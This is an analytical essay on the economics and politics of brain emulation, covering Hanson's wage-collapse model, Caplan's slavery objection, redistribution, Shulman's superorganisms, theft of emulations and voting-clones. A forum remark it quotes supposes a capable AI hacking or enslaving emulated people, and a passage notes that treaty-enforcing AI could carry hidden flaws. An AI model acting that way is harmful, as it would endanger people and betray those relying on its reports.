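In Hanson's model, output Y depends on technology A, labour L, ordinary computers M and all other capital K, with exponents that set how much each input matters. Labour is the sum of human workers and machines able to replace them. While such machines are too expensive to buy, wages rise with output per person. Once they are worth buying, investors buy them until they earn the same return as ordinary computers, and wages then fall as fast as computer prices. With Hanson's cautious numbers, growth rises from 4.3% a year to 45%, so output doubles every 18 months. People who owned a steady share of the capital could therefore become much richer even as their wages collapsed. Anyone who had only a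 wage would lose nearly all their income, which raises the question of redistribution.

In the same model, human wages instead rise with output if customers want some services only from a human. Hanson represents these exclusively human jobs by reducing labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.05 after machines arrive, rather than to zero. Output still doubles every 27 months. Dourado, in *The behavioral economics of strong AI*, thinks Hanson has the straightforward economics exactly right but that people's behaviour might change the outcome. A lasting preference for human nurses or priests would be an example of such behaviour.

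Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe another way for human wages to survive. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, people will always have work, and their wages may rise forever. This is a serious possibility if machines improve step by step, but it is much less likely with successful emulations, because an emulation can do any mental task that its original can.

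### Why a few clans would do most of the work

A firm that needs a thousand lawyers today has to hire some who are merely good, but with copying it could hire the best one a thousand times. Exceptional skill would no longer be scarce, so it would earn little premium. In a passage from the book that Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, an economics site, Hanson concludes that firms would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors if both cost about the same, because the higher cost of lawyers now limits how many firms employ.

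Hanson expects the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most of the wages. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he said that most emulations would be copies of the few hundred most productive humans. According to the Overcoming Bias post *Boost For Being Best*, a worker with no equal can earn more than the runner-up. If an hour of her work is worth $12 to an employer and an hour of the next best clan's work is worth $10, she can earn $2 more per hour than they do and spend it on time off.

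Competition would select for values as well as ability. Of two equally good lawyers, one might agree to be copied only if the copies earn at least $20 an hour, while the other accepts $12. When the wage falls below $20, the first stops making copies, and soon nearly every new lawyer is a copy of the second. Copies inherit their original's values almost exactly, so this selection would work far faster than selection among parents and children. Hanson thinks it would favour people who value life even when it is hard, and who think of a copy's ending much as we think of forgetting a party. Lenders would speed it up by looking for such people. In the long run, he expects the clans that grow to be those that invest well, including in skills and in whatever rest makes them productive, rather than those that copy themselves recklessly.

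The figure of a thousand clans is a guess, and it depends on how much variety an economy needs. Hanson noted in 1994 that a million similar minds would be at a disadvantage in creative work, though in contract law clients might like knowing exactly what they were getting. If each scan cost tens of billions of dollars, as Schons expects at first, only a few people in the world might be emulated. There would then be even fewer clans, but wages might not fall so far, because a clan with no rival in its trade could limit its numbers and charge just under the human wage.

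### Speed, cities and retirement

Hanson assumes that hardware costs rise in proportion to speed. A copy running a thousand times as fast as a human would therefore cost a thousand times as much per hour as one running at human speed, but the same per subjective hour. He expects this to be the typical speed because he thinks the economy would double every month. A worker at that speed would experience about 83 years in a month, enough time for a whole career before her job changed beyond recognition. Most workers would have a subjective age of fifty or more, near their peak, and might work twelve hours of each subjective day.

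The copied workers would live in a few very large cities. Two workers running at a thousand times human speed would have to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet in virtual reality without a noticeable delay. The hardware would therefore be packed together, with cooling pipes taking up about half the city's volume. Workers would hardly notice the heat because they would spend their leisure and most of their working hours in comfortable virtual surroundings, which would cost little compared with running a brain.

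Hanson thinks that minds become less flexible as they adapt to what they know, so after a few subjective centuries a worker could no longer compete. She could then retire cheaply by running more slowly. Slate Star Codex gives an example in which a year at normal speed costs $100 and a retired worker has saved $10. At 1% interest she earns 10 cents a year, enough to run at a thousandth of normal speed for as long as the bank and the computer last. A week of her life would take about 19 years. Wars and revolutions would put her at risk, because they would seem to her to come every few minutes or hours.

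These details are much less certain than the argument about wages. If emulations could run at only five times human speed, the memo's upper estimate for present hardware, a subjective century would take twenty years. No emulation could complete a career in a month, and two colleagues could talk comfortably across an ocean. Wages would still fall, because they depend on the cost of a subjective hour of thought, not on the emulation's speed.

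### Caplan's obedient copies

Bryan Caplan is an economist and a close friend of Hanson's. He accepts that such an economy would make humans rich, but he thinks Hanson has badly misjudged what the workers would be like. Caplan (2016) argues that a large majority would be "effectively slaves with little human personality":

1. Most people would not regard copies as human, so the law would not protect them.
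2. Humans would choose which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. Without moral or legal limits, they would follow their own interests.
3. Apart from morality and law, the only reason not to enslave a worker is that her owner doesn't know how much she can do. Choosing docile people makes enslaving them even easier.
4. Copying supplies the missing information. An owner could give a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and demand the same from all the others under threat of pain.
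5. Human control would last, because treating the copies well would cost more as their numbers grew, and docile copies would not rebel.

Hanson's simplest reply is that slavery isn't very profitable when wages are near subsistence. If a copy earns $10 an hour and costs $9.80 to run, an owner who takes the difference gains 20 cents an hour and has to pay for guards out of it. This is a good answer for the lowest wages, but Hanson's estimate allows wages of up to four times the cost of hardware. If some of that difference paid for leisure, an owner who could abolish the leisure without losing output could gain a lot.

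The more important dispute is therefore about whether threats increase output. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson says that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work, and that nobody gets creativity or initiative out of the world's best workers by torturing them. Caplan's counterexample, in his list of ten objections on Econlib, is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who built the bomb while fearing execution if they failed. They are one case, and they had other reasons to work hard, but they show that people can do difficult intellectual work while afraid.

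After reading up on the economics of slavery, Hanson reports in Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery* that owners historically gave slaves in complex jobs more discretion and often let them keep some of what they earned. He expects ordinary debt to give investors most of what they want without slavery's damage to motivation. He found no data on how owners valued docility, but the personality research he consulted links it partly to neuroticism, which makes people less productive. He concedes, however, that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single productive slave could fill a whole sector.

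He also points out, in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, that the first scans would destroy the brain. The first people scanned would therefore be volunteers who expected decent treatment, unless someone scanned them against their will. Volunteering protects them only if the promises made to them still hold for the millionth copy, after decades of subjective time, when the original person can no longer withdraw her consent.

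Speed also affects Caplan's argument. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, noted that an owner who checks on fast copies once a day sees them about once every three years of their time. That is too seldom to hold them to an exact standard. At five times human speed, the gap would be only five days, and Caplan's scheme for measuring and threatening workers would be far more practical. Hanson's independent professionals are therefore more believable at the speeds he imagines than at those present hardware allows.

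Caplan checked pages chosen at random and judged the book 80% wrong. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted 63% from the same verdicts, and said the figure would be 31% if Caplan didn't think of copies as robot-like. Their disagreement doesn't affect the wage formula, because a slave's labour also sells for about what it costs. But it does affect who keeps any money left over and nearly everything the book predicts about how copies live.

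### Growth, property and what would be lost

Caplan calls the monthly doubling of the economy Hanson's "single craziest claim". He expects zoning, scarce natural resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks to prevent it, and would be amazed if emulation even doubled the present growth rate. Hanson replies that the same reasoning would have ruled out the jumps from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. But two past jumps are weak evidence for a third jump of any particular size. Caplan is probably right that the economy would not double every month, but the wage argument depends only on copies being cheap, which could happen in an economy that grew quite slowly.

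The forecast depends more on the assumption that owners keep their property. Hanson hopes that emulations would leave humans' property alone, as people today leave pensioners' property alone, because everyone relies on the same laws. Caplan answers that even a 0.5% chance of expropriation in each generation of copies comes to about 40% per human year. His figure requires about a hundred generations a year. If copies ran at a thousand times human speed and a generation took 25 of their years, there would be forty generations a year and the chance would be 18%. Hanson says he only ever offered "a reasonable hope". After the two debated, Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson had given a 30% chance that emulations would exterminate humanity within a year of their creation. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30%. Even if 30% is an upper limit, the owners' gains look insecure.

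Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Slate Star Codex, objects to what competition would do to the copies. If engineers could remove a worker's sex drive and her wish to think about anything but the task, he expects they would, until copies were "lobotomized and drugged until they become effectively inhuman". He isn't sure what it would mean for such a worker to be conscious. Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that these traits are useful. Breaks make people more productive, mind wandering helps them notice hidden problems, and love helps them form working relationships. He may be right about the first generation, because nobody would know how to alter their minds very much. But if these traits survive because they are useful, they will last only until somebody finds a cheaper substitute, and Hanson offers no long-term assurances.

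### If engineered AI does the work for less

Hanson's forecast depends on a long period in which only a copy of a human mind can replace a human mind. In the book he estimated that other AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016) described a related assumption, that human-level intelligence is hard to understand, as among the most doubtful, and that assumption looks much weaker ten years later.

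Under the wage formula, employers pay no more than the cheapest worker who can do the job, so if an AI can do it, the AI's running cost sets the wage. At $2 per chip-hour, a leading AI model that occupies 8 to 16 chips costs $16 to $32 an hour. Once computing costs have halved eight times, when an emulation first undercuts the $200-an-hour professional, the AI would cost 6 to 13 cents an hour.

In Hanson's growth model, any machine that can replace a person lowers human wages, whether or not it is an emulation. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar case for engineered AI. If the number of AI workers grows much faster than the supply of factories, machines and other capital, each extra worker adds less to output, and wages crash. Owners of capital still gain, perhaps sooner than in Hanson's version. With engineered AI, the clans, the spurs and the selection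 for people who value a hard life all disappear from the forecast, because nobody would pay to copy human workers.

Emulated people might still exist as investors. Hanson suggested in 1994 that someone who uploaded, refused to be copied and lived on her capital could be effectively immortal. At $1.22 an hour, a year of uninterrupted life at normal speed would cost her about $10,700.

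## Whether copying minds would end elite rule or reproduce it

If wages fell as far as Hanson forecasts, anyone without capital, including an emulated person, would depend on the people who owned the computers, land and companies.

The bioethicist James Hughes called this forecast a "dismal, elitist utopia". In his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*, he read Hanson as describing a few very successful emulated people who ruled over a huge population working for subsistence. Hanson found the passage in March 2006 and protested on the mailing list of the World Transhumanist Association, a group that promoted using technology to enhance people. The two argued there into April, and each later wrote a closing statement.

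### Misreading and real disagreement

Hughes misread Hanson's 1994 essay in several places. The essay doesn't say that an elite would rule, and it never mentions gross domestic product, which Hughes called its sole measure of success. It doesn't dismiss redistribution either, since Hanson wrote that politicians would do better to tax copies and compensate the losers than to ban copying. Hughes conceded during the debate that the essay didn't explicitly describe a concentration of wealth. In his closing statement he accepted that Hanson had meant to forecast the economy he described rather than recommend it, though Hughes remained sceptical.

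He had some excuse. Hanson's essay says that "strong social hierarchies might develop" among emulated people, whose bodies and speeds would vary enormously, and that some might seem like gods to others. Hanson leaves the tax to politicians, if voters force them to act. He also argues that copying could make almost everyone better off, and readers can easily mistake this for a promise that it would.

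Hanson said that his lightly regulated economy was only a starting point, to which economists add policies. He said that his model was consistent with either high or low concentration of capital, and that he made no prediction about a few very rich emulated people. The model therefore neither implies nor rules out the elite that Hughes expected. Hughes based his expectation on history. He thought that radical new technology changes who the owners are, and that people get equality only by fighting for it.

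Hanson and Hughes disagree about how much people who don't exist yet matter, a question economics can't settle. Hanson thinks it is good to create someone whose life is worth living, so if a policy raises wages by preventing vast numbers of copies, he counts the lives it prevents as a loss. Hughes thinks only existing people have rights and would let a state limit copying.

Hughes and Hanson also disagreed about whether to support equality before deciding how to measure it. Hughes wanted to live in a roughly equal society, and said that moving money from rich to poor would be enough, regardless of how many there were of each and whether they were human or emulated. Hanson answered that he couldn't tell who the poor would be.

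### Who would count as poor

The question is hard. In an invented example, one clan has a million copies who each earn 1 a year, and another has ten copies who also earn 1 each. An unscanned human lives on dividends of 100.

| | Members | Income per head | Income of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large clan | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Small clan | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Human | 1 | 100 | 100 |

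The human has the highest individual income, a hundred times a copy's, but the large clan has by far the highest total income, 10,000 times the human's.

Suppose a government takes 1% of every copy's income and gives it to the human. The large clan pays 10,000, the small clan pays 0.1, and the human's income rises to about 10,100. This looks unfair if incomes are compared per head, because copies with an income of 1 are paying someone who already had 100, but it looks fair if they are compared per clan, because nearly all the money comes from a clan with an income of a million. The small clan is poorer than the human by either measure, so the government would have to exempt it to avoid an obvious injustice.

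Hanson had noted the problem in a footnote to his 1994 essay, where he wrote that his proposed tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich if one counts each copy separately.

If the government took the human's whole income and divided it among the copies, each would get about 0.0001. Hughes's rule, applied per head, would therefore ruin the human without noticeably helping anyone else. The result would be less extreme if there were fewer copies per human.

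How poor someone is depends on their needs as well as their income. In a reply to a review of his book, Hanson apparently guessed that a typical copy would have about 10% more than subsistence. A copy who earns 1 would then need about 0.91. If the human earns 100 and needs 95 to stay alive, she has only about 5% more than subsistence, so by this measure she is the poorest.

Hanson thought a biological person's higher costs should count for much less if she could become an emulation and refused. Hughes partly agreed, and compared her to a disabled person in a future society who turns down an effective treatment. But he also thought that treating everyone who stayed biological as undeserving would be a political problem. The comparison is also poor while scanning destroys the brain, because a government that made its help conditional on a scan would be asking people to accept what many would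 regard as death.

Whether copies could dominate as an elite depends most on whether the members of a clan act together. If the members of the large clan each saved their surplus of 0.09 and pooled it, they could invest about 90,000 a year, 900 times the human's whole income. Separately, each would have almost nothing to invest. In 2006 Hanson leaned towards treating copies as separate people because they would soon diverge, but in a later post on Overcoming Bias he expected clans to make sense as units of reputation and governance. If clans do work this way, a government that looked only at individual incomes would miss much of their power.

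### Talent, inheritance and shares

Emulation might weaken existing elites because lenders choosing whom to copy would have little reason to care who anyone's parents were. A talented lawyer from a poor family could found the largest clan of copies in her profession, and an heir would need useful skills to do the same.

But the lawyer's clan would grow more in number than in wealth, because each copy's wage would fall as more copies were made. The heir would keep his shares, which would gain value as the economy grew. Inheritance would therefore have less effect on who works and more on who is rich.

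The choice of whom to copy would also preserve some old advantages. Hanson thought there might be far more male than female emulations, because lenders would choose from the highest achievers, most of whom are now men. People who succeeded partly because of good schools or family connections would also benefit.

Share ownership is a better argument that copying minds would benefit people widely, and Hanson stated its conditions in 1994. Most humans would need to hold about the same fraction of their wealth in each kind of capital, including shares in the firms that lend to copies, and enough of the copies' wages would have to go towards repaying those loans. If both conditions held, humans could stop working and still get richer.

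A simple calculation shows how much people would need to own. Suppose a fraction s of someone's income comes from capital, her wages disappear, and her income from capital becomes g times as large. She is better off only if:

s · g > 1

Someone who earns 50 in wages and 50 in dividends needs her dividends to double to make up for losing her wages. In Hanson's cautious growth model, that takes about 18 months if she keeps a steady share of the capital. Someone who earns 50 in wages and 2 in dividends needs her dividends to grow 26-fold, which takes about seven years. If her wages fell quickly, she would have to sell shares to buy food long before then. Someone who owns no capital could not replace her wages this way.

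Hanson suggested letting people trade part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds, which spread their money over many companies. They would have to make the trade early, because once investors expected wages to collapse, nobody would pay much for a claim on future wages. He also pointed out that tax laws encourage people to put too much of their wealth into property. He added that even if people could spread their investments, many might choose not to and later demand that politicians fix their mistake.

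Hughes asked whether Hanson meant to give fund shares to everyone in rich and poor countries, and said he would welcome that. This was the closest the two came to agreeing on an income policy. But for the billions of people who live on a few dollars a day, the shares would have to be a gift, since their future wages wouldn't buy many.

Even if every human owned shares, the copies might see humans as a hereditary upper class. In Bet On It's *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan describes humans in this economy as "true rentiers" who hold most of the wealth and no longer contribute anything. If eight billion people shared that wealth, no small group of humans would dominate the others, but the copies could greatly outnumber humans and still own very little.

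### The price of the first scans

The first reason to expect a new elite is the cost of entry. Schons attributes the gap between the cost of the first human connectome (about $100 billion) and that of each later one (tens of billions) to start-up costs, especially microscopes. Whoever paid for the first scan could therefore do the next one for much less than a newcomer, and few governments or companies could compete.

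They would also decide whose brain to scan. Hanson suggested that if permission to dissect their brains was easier to get, many of the first emulated people might be cryonics patients, whose bodies were frozen after death in the hope of revival. If the first emulation combined data from many brains, as Schons expects, there would be no single original person or heirs to bargain with the company over how it used the copies.

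High scanning costs would limit how many different people were copied, even if each was copied many times. If a scan cost $20 billion, scanning a thousand people to found competing clans of copies would cost $20 trillion. But a company that made a million copies from one scan would spend only $20,000 per copy on scanning, and with a billion copies it would spend $20. A comment on Overcoming Bias, apparently by Hanson, predicts enough destructive scans to fill an economy of emulated people. That is plausible once scanning gets cheaper or early copies prove profitable, but by then the owners of the first clans would already have customers, data and money to lend.

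Hanson has come to expect great inequality. In a post on Overcoming Bias, he describes the top of the wealth distribution with a power law, in which the number of people who own more than x is proportional to x^(−a), so a smaller a means more inequality. He puts a at about 1.4 today and expects it to fall to about 1, because longer lives would let fortunes diverge further. If everyone's wealth followed such a curve, the richest 1% would own about 27% of the total when a is 1.4. When a is 1, their share depends on the size of the population, and for a billion people it would be about 78%.

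He thinks that even if a few hundred clans supplied most of the copies, probably no individual, clan, company, city or nation would hold more than a third of the total in its category, and that competition could remain strong. This limit offers little protection against elite dominance, because three clans with a third each would own everything. Everyone else might have no influence, even if those clans competed fiercely with one another.

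Wealth would also buy time to think, because running a copy faster costs more. A summary of a 2017 talk by Hanson mentions a class hierarchy of processing speeds. A rich copy could have what felt like a week to prepare for a meeting, while a poor copy had only an hour.

### Whether delay makes inequality worse

Hughes wanted governments to slow the transition down. Hanson had argued in 1994 that delay would increase inequality:

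1. Politicians hold up emulation, but computers keep getting cheaper.
2. When emulation finally arrives, its owners can run the first emulated people very fast and in huge numbers.
3. These early copies gain experience and a reputation before anyone else can compete.
4. Billions of copies of the first few dozen people fill almost every kind of job.

He concluded that people who wanted a fairer transition might prefer to speed up the technology. If computing followed Sandberg and Bostrom's trend for ordinary computers, a twenty-year delay would make it about 1,300 times cheaper, so a company that could have afforded one copy before the delay could start with about 1,300 after it.

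Other work supports the first half of this argument. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, also conclude that earlier emulation looks safer, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, ran 100,000 simulations with random dates for the arrival of adequate hardware, scanning and neuroscience. Hardware came last in 56% of the runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. When hardware came last, $1 million could initially buy at most one emulation. When neuroscience or scanning came last, it could buy many, and in extreme runs billions. Sandberg warns that the results largely reflect his own guesses.

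The model supports the link between cheap hardware and a sudden start, but slow progress in neuroscience can cause the gap even if politicians don't. Faster progress in neuroscience and scanning would narrow the gap, while faster progress in chips would widen it.

The rest of Hanson's argument, from a sudden start to lasting inequality, is weaker. He made it conditional on scans being very expensive compared with copies, or on hardware being cheap enough to run even the first emulations very fast. A delay might also make scans cheaper, so the first group could include thousands of people instead of a few dozen. In a later post on inequality, Hanson also says that early adopters gained less from each successive economic transition, partly because people have become better at sharing information. If that pattern continued, the first clans would find it harder to keep their lead.

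Hanson was writing about delaying the first emulation, whereas Hughes wanted to slow the transition after it had begun, if the economy started doubling every few weeks. If a law limited each clan to a thousand copies for the first five years, for example, early clans couldn't fill every job and other people would have time to be scanned, which would reduce the advantage that worried Hanson. The delay would also give governments time to distribute shares before wages fell.

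Hanson's claim is therefore a good objection to a ban that lets chips improve while scanning stays expensive, but it isn't a general reason to hurry.

### What each remedy requires of a state

Hanson's strongest argument against Hughes's remedies is that they would be hard to enforce. Hanson imagines an emulated businessman called John Smith who needs 10,000 workers. Each costs $1 a year to run, but the legal minimum wage is $100 a year. Obeying the law would cost Smith $1,000,000 a year. He could instead secretly run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies would be unlikely to report him.

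To stop him, officials would have to inspect every computer that could run a copy efficiently, or work out how many people it must have taken to make each product. Other countries would have to do the same, or businesses would move to wherever wages were unregulated. Hanson doubted that any government could keep wages at more than ten times their natural level.

Hughes agreed that this would take global governance, but he expected enforcement to become cheaper. He pointed out that police can't watch every road, but a tracker in every car could catch every speeding driver. He accepted that such tools threaten privacy and thought voters should decide how much enforcement they wanted. But as long as each copy needs thousands of chips, Smith couldn't hide 10,000 copies, so Hanson's argument applies only once computing is vastly cheaper.

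| Remedy | What the state must do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Wide share ownership | Protect property, and give shares to people who have none | It has to act before wages fall |
| Tax on copies, paid to humans | Count the copies that each owner runs | Copies near subsistence can't pay much |
| Basic income | Tax capital, and decide whether copies qualify | Paying every copy would reward copying |
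| Minimum wage or shorter hours | Inspect computers and prevent evasion abroad | Owners can run hidden copies |
| Limits on copying | Make the same inspections and forbid new copies | It prevents lives that the copies might value |

Employers might end up bearing a tax on copies. If a typical copy earns only 10% more than subsistence, a tax above about 9% of her income would leave her unable to pay for her own computing, so employers would have to pay more or people would make fewer copies. Hanson's 1994 essay also warns that especially heavy taxes on emulated people might make conflict with humans more likely.

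Hughes supported a basic income, a regular payment to everyone. If every copy received enough to cover its running costs, anyone could make more copies at public expense. The state would have to exclude copies, make one payment per clan of copies, or limit copying. Hughes was willing to limit copying. He compared labour laws for copies to compulsory schooling, which stopped parents from profiting from their children's work and gave them less economic reason to have children.

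He also proposed reserving at least 30% of each copy's computing time for her own use. If employers had to pay for that time, an hour of work would cost them about 43% more. Employers would be far less tempted to evade this rule than a hundredfold minimum wage, so a state with limited powers of inspection might be able to enforce it.

In *Em Redistribution*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicts that governments would choose to do little about differences in the size of clans, because they have almost never taken from large families to help small ones. Most copies would earn similar wages near subsistence, so there would also be less of the individual income inequality that governments usually try to reduce. If the same redistribution system included humans, he expects it to move money from them to the copies. It might require humans to become emulations before receiving aid.

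Hanson also notes that large rises in top tax rates have mostly followed wars in which more than 2% of the population served. In the United States, for example, the top rate rose from 15% to 67% in 1917. He takes this as weak evidence that redistribution among copies would depend on how often their cities fought expensive wars. Governments might treat a clan of a million copies differently from a human family, since the copies might act together. But they would need a new reason to tax a clan for its size, even though its size could be the main source of its power.

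Giving people shares requires the least surveillance, because officials need to know who owns companies, not how many minds are running on a computer. It would do little for copies who started in debt, and somebody would have to give up the shares or pay for them. But giving people shares doesn't depend on emulation arriving first. In another footnote to his 1994 essay, Hanson gives the same advice about diversifying and saving for a future in which AI comes before emulation. Shares could still support people if engineered AI took their jobs, whereas a tax on copies would raise nothing because there would be no copies.

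## Who would command the copies

Owning shares protects people only while somebody enforces their ownership. Even if a government gave every citizen a stake in the companies that run emulated people, a general with enough obedient soldiers could seize those shares. Rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders, but soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd and clerks sometimes leak documents. A ruler who could fill the army and the civil service with copies of a few people who always obey would be free of that check.

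### Copies that accept deletion

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would favour people who put their group before themselves. He used "superorganism" for a group of related emulated people who are each ready to die for the group's shared aims. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Copies of one person start with the same motives and loyalties.
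2. Some people would accept deletion, or a return to an earlier saved state, if the group gained by it.
3. Groups of such people would be more productive than others, and their members could trust each other.
4. In a competitive market, a small advantage would let them outbid everyone else for computers.
5. Countries that banned them would fall behind countries that didn't, and would have to give up the ban or risk conquest.
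6. Superorganisms would therefore come to dominate, unless some worldwide authority prevented it.

Some people might accept deletion because they think what matters is whether anybody with their memories and character carries on, so deleting a recent copy is no great loss. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that you survive if a machine destroys your body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought that you die. But the survey asked about a successor, and a superorganism also needs its members to care about copies who exist alongside them. Other people might accept deletion even though they regard it as death, as soldiers accept the risk of dying for their country. Even if few people would accept deletion, copies of just one of them could make up an entire army.

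Short-lived copies, which Hanson calls "spurs," already give part of the productivity advantage. Shulman adds that a superorganism could experiment with education by teaching a thousand copies in a thousand ways, keeping the best student as the model for the next generation, and deleting the rest. But copies who cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape. Some of the lessons would work only on that particular brain, so rivals couldn't catch up by imitating them.

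A superorganism needs only a small productivity advantage to push self-interested copies out of the market. If a self-interested copy earns $1.00 an hour on a rented computer and a member of a superorganism earns $1.10 on the same machine, the superorganism will keep making copies until the rent reaches $1.10. The self-interested copy can then no longer afford the computer she runs on. This applies only to copies who live on wages, because a copy who owned her computer could remain less productive for as long as she liked.

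For the international part of the argument, Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other in a surprise attack, but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Ordinary people would face a 90% chance of death, so they would have a strong reason not to attack. A superorganism might see the losses as routine deletion, because it could replace its members once it had built new computers.

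Growing back tenfold takes 3.3 doublings. If the stock of computers doubles every month, as in Hanson's fastest forecast, that takes a little over three months. If it doubles every 18 months, as in his cautious model, rebuilding takes five years, and a third country could attack in the meantime. Other countries could also change what they threaten, since the members of such groups don't fear for themselves. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative proposals, suggest punishing the groups through their shared goals, or punishing whoever created them.

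### From trusted copies to one coalition

A government that trusts one person could test her thoroughly, save her in that state and copy her billions of times. If it replaced each copy with a fresh one after a short period of work, the copies' loyalties would not have time to change. Shulman points out that these copies could serve as police, with one officer for each remaining resident. They could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship equally well.

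He thinks the same method could make treaties work between governments that don't trust each other:

1. Each government is staffed by copies of its own trusted people, and supplies some of them to joint inspection teams.
2. The teams run inside openly published software that protects them from tampering, and every member can check what the team sees.
3. Each member has an independent way to warn the world of a violation. Messages are short and public, which makes it hard to hide codes in them.
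4. The inspectors regularly return to an earlier saved state, so they forget any military secrets they saw.

A country could then admit inspectors without helping its enemies plan an attack. If more and more countries joined, they could form a single coalition able to enforce its rules everywhere, which Bostrom calls a "singleton". Shulman sees some good in this, because a coalition could stop rival groups from adopting alterations that make workers more productive but risk driving them insane. But it could also impose terrible values on everyone, with nobody left outside to resist.

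Hanson's reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, treats the paper as extra support for Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. An important difference is that no member of Shulman's coalition has to become vastly more intelligent than the others. The coalition depends on trust, and several things could prevent that trust from spreading.

An inspector who is software sees only what her computer shows her. If one government can secretly alter the hardware, her honesty gives the other governments little assurance that her reports are accurate. Bostrom and Shulman discuss a similar problem with "treaty bots", AI systems that would enforce agreements. Two rivals could build one together, but the more skilled side might hide a flaw in it. The less skilled side could instead design it and the more skilled side inspect it, but the less skilled side may not be able to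 build one that is good enough.

Bostrom and Shulman think AI would help more with enforcing deals than with reaching them. Two superorganisms that could both be trusted completely might still fight over who gets what. Smaller groups could also get in the way. Companies that became better at forming cartels, for example, could use that ability to block the governments trying to regulate them. Distance would eventually make a coalition impossible, so Shulman thinks it would have to form before emulated people spread through space.

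I find the first three steps of Shulman's argument more convincing than the rest. Copies who share a purpose could plausibly trust each other, at least for short tasks. The step to world domination also depends on extreme competition, very fast growth and inspectors whose computers nobody can tamper with.

### Stealing a person

A thief can steal an emulated person by copying her, and she might never find out. The copy would wake up with all her memories, in surroundings that the thief controlled completely. Bostrom and Shulman say that this kind of piracy can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking, and that it could happen invisibly inside a private computer.

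*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival, raises the danger that your mind might run on an operating system whose controller doesn't have your interests at heart. It adds that this may be more worrying if you believe the emulation would really be you.

Saved states make the victim's position worse. A thief who wants a password can lie to her or threaten her. If she refuses, he can restore the saved copy and try something else, and she won't remember the earlier attempts. If each new approach had an independent 1% chance of working, 300 of them would give him a 95% chance of success.

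Someone who steals an emulation gets a trained worker and her secrets, and can also experiment on her. Bostrom and Shulman warn that attackers could test exact copies for psychological weaknesses, then use what they learned against the whole clan of copies. A thief who stole one palace guard could learn how to get past every guard copied from the same woman.

Theft would also make conquest more profitable. Bombing a country kills its workers and destroys what they produce, but an attacker who hacked a country of emulated people could replace the population and keep the computers running. If the victims couldn't tell who had attacked them, threats of retaliation wouldn't deter anyone.

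For now, an emulation's size would give some protection against theft. Sending a 3-petabyte emulation over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four weeks, during which somebody might notice. The thief would then need tens of thousands of chips to run it. These obstacles would stop most criminals but not a large government, and the protection would weaken as computers got cheaper.

### When openness helps

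In their study of whether emulation is dangerous, Eckersley and Sandberg focus on the contest between attackers and defenders of computers. They think emulation is comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their computing time, but more likely to destabilise relations between countries if thieves can easily take it. Stolen computing time is worth some money today, but in a world of emulated people it could also be used to run more workers or soldiers.

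A thread on a science-fiction forum, *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, calls one of their scenarios, "The Attacker Always Wins", especially disturbing. One participant adds that a highly capable non-human AI could probably hack or enslave an emulated person fairly easily. This is a casual remark on a fan site, but it matters if engineered AI comes first, because attackers would then have AI help from the start.

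Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that openness would make emulation safer if computers can be kept secure. With published software, more groups could run emulated people, and outsiders could look for hidden controls. If computers can't be kept secure, openness may be more dangerous, since anyone who stole a scan would already have the program to run it. They tentatively favour open research and free software because some arguments suggest that security is achievable.

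A project could publish its emulation software and keep its brain scans private. Outsiders would then get most of the benefit without getting copies of the people scanned. But publishing the software would do little to spread power while each emulation needed a data centre.

Eckersley and Sandberg favour an early arrival because it would be more gradual. They also think, less firmly, that it may be safer if people scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. If a thousand scans were already in storage when somebody solved the last problem in modelling neurons, a thousand clans could start at about the same time, and none would have years alone in the market. That would spread power only if different people held the scans. If one company held them all, it would just have more candidates to choose from.

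### One vote per person

Elections depend on nobody being able to manufacture voters. Suppose 100 million people will vote, and a candidate makes slightly more than 100 million copies of herself the night before. Running the copies for the hour they need to vote would cost about $4 trillion at $40,000 an hour per copy. If the price had fallen to $1.22 an hour, the total would be about $122 million, far less than a major American presidential campaign spends.

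Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect constitutions to change before anyone can win an election by paying for the most "voting-clones". One option is for the maker of a copy to share her own vote with it. Another is to give each original person one vote and divide it equally among everyone copied from her. The two rules differ once copies make more copies. Suppose Anna makes one copy, Beth, and Beth then makes 999 more:

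| Rule | Anna's vote | Vote of Beth and each of her copies | Whole clan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per person | 1 | 1 | 1,001 |
| One vote per original, divided equally | 1/1,001 | 1/1,001 | 1 |
| Each maker shares her own vote | 1/2 | 1/2,000 | 1 |

If the clan divides its vote equally among its members, Beth can reduce Anna's influence by making more copies. If each maker instead splits her own vote with her copies, Beth can only dilute her own half. The second rule seems fairer to Anna but is less fair to Beth's copies, who didn't choose to exist.

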